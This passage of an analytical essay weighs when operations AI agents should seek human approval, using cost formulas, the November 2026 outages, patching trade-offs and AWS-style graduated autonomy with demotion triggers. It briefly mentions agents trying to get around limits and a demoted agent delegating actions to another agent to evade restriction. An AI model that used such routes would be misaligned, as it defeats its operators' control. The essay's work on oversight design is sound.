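The easy decisions do not require precise numbers. With a $5,000 loss, the agent should restart the service without asking unless approval would reduce the chance of harm by more than 40 percentage points. With a $10 million loss, it should ask unless approval would reduce that chance by less than 0.02 percentage points. No plausible error in the estimates would reverse either decision. For actions in between, such as rolling back a release, the decision can depend on a guess, and an operator without evidence has good reason to guess pessimistically. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for evidence, since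 *Act or Escalate?* proves that misjudged probabilities raise the expected cost.

The incident Hochstein fears is harder to price. If agents save $2,000 on each of 1,000 incidents a year, they save $2 million a year, and one $10 million disaster every five years would cancel those savings. Nobody has seen enough of these disasters to estimate their frequency or cost, so Hochstein and Tane could accept the same rule and reach opposite conclusions.

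**Repeated errors.** The rule covers one action at a time, but an agent may repeat the same mistake across many services. Suppose a wrong network setting costs $5,000 on one service. If the agent applies it to 200 services at once, the loss is $1 million, or more if the services depend on each other. If one approval for the whole batch still costs $2,000, the agent should ask before changing more than 80 services. The loss used in the rule should therefore be the largest that one mistaken belief could cause before something stops the agent.

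*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds this into the choice of how many actions to review. If $a$ is the share of actions without review, $c_r$ the cost of reviewing one, $h$ the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and $\beta$ a measure of how fast errors spread through other unreviewed actions, the average cost per action is

$$C(a) = (1-a)\,c_r + a\,h\,(1+\beta a)$$

Without spread, $\beta$ is zero and the best policy is to review everything or nothing, whichever is cheaper. With spread, the best share can lie in between:

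$$a^* = \frac{c_r - h}{2\beta h}$$

For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the cost of review, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives 0.78 as the best share of actions to leave unreviewed, so people would review about a fifth. That result implies a $\beta$ of about 1.28, and with that value reviewing nothing would cost only about 3% more. In this example, the exact share matters much less than which actions people review, and the formula cannot identify those because it treats all actions alike.

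**Losses to outsiders.** A company tends to count only the losses it pays for. Suppose an outage caused by a cloud company's agent would cost the company $300,000 in credits and its customers another $5 million, and letting the agent act without approval raises the chance of an outage by 0.5 percentage points. The company's own expected loss rises by $1,500, which is less than the $2,000 cost of approval, so it would let the agent act alone. If it also counts its customers' losses, the increase is $26,500, and the agent should ask for approval.

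Delay can also cost customers money. If the agent is trying to end an outage that will cost them another $50,000 while an engineer considers the request, the agent should act after all. The operator will get the wrong answer unless it counts outsiders' losses both from waiting and from letting the agent act. The operator isn't entitled to set a price on some losses, such as a patient's injury when a hospital system fails, and for these a fixed limit makes more sense than a calculation.

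Approval prevents less harm if engineers get worse at judging what to approve. If the rate of harm with approval increases from 0.5% to 0.9%, the break-even loss rises from $400,000 to $2 million. The rule then supports far more autonomy even though the agent has not improved. More autonomy also gives engineers less practice, which makes their approval even less effective.

Bainbridge recommended regular practice of manual skills, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve skills that cannot keep up with the work. They want engineers to design the agents' limits and check the data used to evaluate the agents. That may be right for routine repairs. However, Malesevic and Heiser, in Google's companion post, require every agent to have a backup, automated or manual, and want continuity plans to cover AI failures. The rule for single actions leaves out the cost of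 training people for a manual backup, but an operator should count it as part of the cost of autonomy.

A company that waits for evidence may lose business to one that does not, especially if failures are rare and savings show up every quarter. Goldstein cites a KPMG survey in which 62% of US technology leaders said pressure to deliver quickly and cheaply had forced compromises in areas including security. Lost business can be a real cost of delay, but competitive pressure also distorts the estimates. A manager whose performance review depends on AI adoption has an incentive to believe the agent is safe. Much of the published advice comes from companies that sell agents or the tools to run them, including AWS, NeuBird and Tane's polylane. Someone whose targets do not depend on adoption should estimate the harm.

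### When approval is too slow

Attackers put the strongest pressure on approval. In autumn 2026, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The US National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to install the patches immediately or take their systems offline, and Goldstein writes that attackers were exploiting the flaws within days. As an information chief, Goldstein used to let other organisations try a new patch first, in case it broke something, but now considers that a luxury.

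A series of outages that November seemed to many people to confirm that events were moving too fast for human control. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe what happened:

- On 11 November, Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed worldwide, partly because of a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had begun installing in the summer.
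- On 13 November, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours.
- On 16 November, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November, Apple, Marriott and the NSA all had outages. Apple blamed an internal update.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that these outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft added that AI and agents did not cause its outage. In a separate event, an attack breached an unclassified CIA system. The outages therefore do not show that agents are dangerous in operations, or that attackers now act faster than people can approve responses.

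They do show that hurried or faulty changes can take down important systems without an attacker. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the NSA's outage to the PHP patches, after which some systems did not "come back up" as expected. The NSA itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the outage came from fixing flaws that AI had helped to find.

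People who argue that human approval makes patching too slow often combine the wait for approval with the wait to see whether a patch is safe. Suppose each hour without a patch costs a company $5,000 in expected damage from attacks. Waiting fifteen minutes for an engineer's approval would cost $1,250, while waiting a day to see whether the patch breaks other companies' systems would cost $120,000. The company could keep the approval and shorten the day-long wait, or have people approve a class of urgent patches beforehand so that an agent can install them at any hour.

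The agent should still install the patch on a few machines first. This would take perhaps half an hour and would reveal whether the patch stops systems from restarting. Neither this test nor an engineer approving the fix in the summer would have caught Microsoft's defect, which went unnoticed for months.

Automatic rollback needs care because, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn, when many changes follow each other quickly, returning to the last good version may also remove security patches made in between. If an urgent patch fails its trial, the agent should leave the other machines alone and call an engineer, who can decide whether to take them offline. Disconnecting a single suspect machine is better suited to full autonomy, since people can reconnect it and other machines can usually take over its work.

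### Taking authority back

An operator who gives an agent authority based on evidence has to withdraw it when the evidence no longer applies. Pan recommends setting the conditions for demotion beforehand, partly because a team that has agreed how to respond to a bad episode is less likely to ban the agent permanently.

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes one such scheme. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions and uses the score to place it in one of four tiers. Every agent starts in the lowest tier, where it can only read. It has to stay above the threshold for all 50 actions to gain a tier, but it loses one immediately if its safety score falls below a set floor, however well it does on other measures. To stop agents from bouncing between tiers, AWS sets the score for promotion five points above the score for demotion. For example,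 an agent needs 76 to enter the third tier and stays there until it drops below 71.

Slow promotion and fast demotion make sense because a week of unnecessary approvals does limited harm, while a week of excessive authority may do much more. But 50 actions are very few. Even if none does harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 6%, and AWS's top tier grants full access with review only afterwards. The tiers also ignore the loss in the cost rule, so an agent could earn its score on harmless restarts and then receive permission to delete storage. Operators who use such scores should set a separate requirement for each type of action.

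For the payment agent, a reasonable set of triggers might be:

| Trigger | What changes at once | What restores the authority |
|---|---|---|
| A repair fails its checks | No more changes in this incident; an engineer takes over | The engineer closes the incident |
| The agent does harm or tries to get around a limit | Read-only access everywhere | The owners find the cause and repeat the tests |
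| Monitoring data is missing or out of date | Every change needs approval | Fresh data |
| The model, instructions or tools change | Every change needs approval | The new version passes its tests and a trial period |
| Six months pass without a review | The permission ends | The owners renew it on recent evidence |

The expiry date in the last row means a permission lapses unless someone argues for keeping it. An agent that has not used its rollback permission for six months has no recent record of doing rollbacks well, and the service has probably changed in the meantime.

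A demoted payment agent could still ask another agent to restart copies for it, so AWS gives a delegated action the lowest tier held by any agent in the chain.

When the model changes, the operator needs to know whether the agent's track record still applies. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE* (2026), Yildiz describes recording live investigations and replaying them with new model versions. Replaying them quickly shows whether a new model still reaches the right diagnosis. But a recording may lack the answers to queries that only the new model would make, and it cannot show what a different repair would have done. The operator therefore also needs to try the agent in a test system, where it can act.

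AWS tests an agent whenever someone changes its instructions, configuration or tools. The tests include attempts to trick the agent, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. Tests triggered only by the operator's own changes would miss an update that a supplier makes to the model. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents, so it has a chance of noticing such an update the next morning.

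Withdrawing authority from agents also creates work. If Malik's agents suddenly needed approval for everything, engineers would face hundreds of hours of reviews a day, possibly during an outage. The operator should decide in advance who will do those reviews and which repairs can wait. Otherwise, the engineers on duty will be tempted to restore the agents' permissions before anyone knows what went wrong.
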